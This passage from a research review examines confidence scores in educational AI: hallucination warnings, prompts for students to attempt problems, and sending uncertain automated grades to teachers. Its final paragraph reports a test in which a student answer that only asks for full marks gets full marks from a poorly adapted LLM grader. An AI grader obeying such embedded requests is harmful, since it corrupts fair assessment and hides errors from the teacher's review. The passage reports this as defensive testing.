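A perfect confidence indicator would have stopped students from copying GPT-4's wrong answers, but probably would not have prevented most of the loss in exam performance. The usual measures of reliance would not show this loss, because they count accepting a right answer as a success. A trial with students should therefore end with new problems that they solve without the system. Dolan (2026) points out in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the GPT-4 trial covered one subject at one school and measured only short-term effects, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere.

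### Warnings about specific errors

*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) tested warnings in a RAG system that answered questions from a US history textbook. Eighteen Stanford undergraduates each received 18 answers: six correct, six with "low-level" hallucinations (small errors that a reader would usually have to look up), and six with "high-level" hallucinations (errors that should have been obvious).

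One group saw no warnings, another saw a general warning like ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes, and the third saw warnings tailored to the problems in each answer. The table shows how often students judged the answers correctly.

| Answer | No warning | General warning | Tailored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Low-level error | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| High-level error | 56% | 69% | 81% |

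Tailored warnings did significantly better than a general warning or no warning, while the general warning was not significantly better than none. But each group had only six people and each percentage comes from 36 judgements, so one or two unusually careful students could have made much of the difference. Every group also did worse on the supposedly obvious errors than on the subtle ones, so the two levels evidently did not match how hard the errors were to spot.

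The researchers planted the errors and did not report how often the warnings missed an error or flagged a correct answer. A real detector would make both kinds of mistake, so the result is a reason to run a larger trial with a real detector, but not a good estimate of the benefit in a classroom.

Some students found the warnings confusing. One asked why the system didn't just give the right answer if it knew enough to warn them, and Zhu and colleagues quote another as saying "I just want the correct answer." This is a fair complaint about a reference tool, but in a classroom, students may learn more by finding the answer themselves. The study did not test what they remembered afterwards.

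### Low confidence as a prompt to check or try

A low confidence score could prompt the student to check a source or attempt the problem, which might be useful practice. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of feedback on statistics exams, suggests that students who confidently notice an error may learn from it, but that a convincing wrong explanation can teach them a false concept without their noticing.

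Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers recommend finding ways to keep people learning when they stop using the chatbot. A chatbot might work better if it expressed doubt only about the answers most likely to be wrong, but this experiment did not test that.

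Telling students to check a source may also achieve little, since people in the statistics experiment missed most of the mistakes even with access to a textbook and a search engine. When confidence in an answer is low, the system should therefore show the relevant textbook passage and indicate what is uncertain, such as which of two formulas applies.

The evidence is better for having students work on the problem themselves. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports an online experiment with four kinds of feedback after a mistake. One was an AI tutor that used questions to guide people towards the right response, and they resolved 64% of their mistakes with its help. The other three were the correct answer alone, a standard explanation, and a standard explanation with a personal one added. These three led to very similar outcomes, which suggests that novices benefit more from guidance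 through a problem than from a better explanation of their mistake.

For practice problems, it makes more sense to ask students for an attempt every time. If the system asked only when its confidence was low, students could still copy the answers most likely to be right. When confidence is high, the system can compare the attempt with its own answer and give a hint. When confidence is low, it can show the textbook passage and offer to send the question to the teacher. Complete beginners may have nothing to attempt, and Tiffany Li, who led the planted-error study, suggests that chatbots may be better saved for later in a course, once students know the basics.

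### Sending uncertain grades to a teacher

Confidence scores are easier to use in grading, because the system can send doubtful cases to a teacher. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiLLER*, tested this on short answers from a university course in data mining. They adapted a small Qwen model to the course, corrected its confidence by temperature scaling, and had it grade 180 new answers. It sent the teacher the 29 answers for which its confidence in the grade was below 50%, including 9 of the 12 it had misgraded by at least two marks.

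Suppose a teacher has 1,000 scripts, each with one short answer, and the system performs as it did in this test. The table shows the results at different thresholds, assuming the teacher's marks are correct.

| Confidence threshold | Scripts reviewed | Large errors left | All errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67 | 256 |
| 45% | 106 | 22 | 189 |
| 50% | 161 | 17 | 150 |
| 60% | 294 | 6 | 94 |

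The first 106 reviews catch about 45 large errors. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% adds 133 reviews and catches only 11 more large errors. The estimate that 17 large errors remain at the 50% threshold is also rough. In the test, 3 of the 151 accepted answers had large errors, which is consistent with 6 to 48 large errors among the 839 accepted scripts here.

The table also leaves out the grading needed to set up the system. The exam had 976 answers, and the researchers used the teacher's grades for 796 of them to adapt and calibrate the model. That left 180 answers, and the system replaced the teacher on 151 of them. It would save much more work if it needed fewer graded answers for setup, or if the calibration carried over from year to year. However, a correction fitted on earlier years left the model overconfident on the new exam.

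Results for other graders vary widely. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) could automatically grade 35% to 65% of the answers in three other sets of short answers, with what it counts as expert-level agreement. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models without adapting them to any course. With errors limited to 10% of automatic decisions, the larger models could make only 4% to 31% of decisions automatically when selected by stated confidence, depending on the question set. Most confidence scores were above 80%, so a threshold of 50% would have sent very few decisions to a teacher.

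The remaining errors may also mostly affect one group of students. In this invented example, 200 of the 1,000 scripts are by students writing in a second language.

| Students | Scripts | Reviewed | Accepted | Large errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 800 | 110 | 690 | 7 (1.0%) |
| Second language | 200 | 51 | 149 | 10 (6.7%) |

Large errors occur in 2% of accepted scripts overall, but the rate is almost seven times as high for second-language students as for the others, even though the teacher reviewed a larger share of the second-language students' scripts. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that the relation between confidence and accuracy often changed with features of the student's answer, although they did not compare groups of students. Groups that write differently could therefore have different error rates at the same confidence score.

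The teacher can't find this problem by checking the scripts sent for review, because the errors are in the scripts the system accepted. The teacher has to regrade a random sample of accepted scripts from each group. If the errors share a cause, such as misspelt technical terms, the system can send every script with that feature to the teacher, whoever wrote it.

*Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) cites evidence that AI graders mark correct work wrong more often than they mark incorrect work right. It proposes a filter that sends every answer with a low AI score to a person and considers only the others for automatic acceptance. This protects students from losing most of their marks to an AI error, but it adds work for the teacher, especially on a hard exam.

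It also gives students a reason to try to trick the system into giving high scores. Raikote and colleagues tested an answer that only asked for full marks, and a version of their grader that was not adapted enough to the course gave it full marks with maximum confidence. No confidence threshold would have sent that answer to the teacher, so the random sample for regrading needs to include answers with the highest scores.
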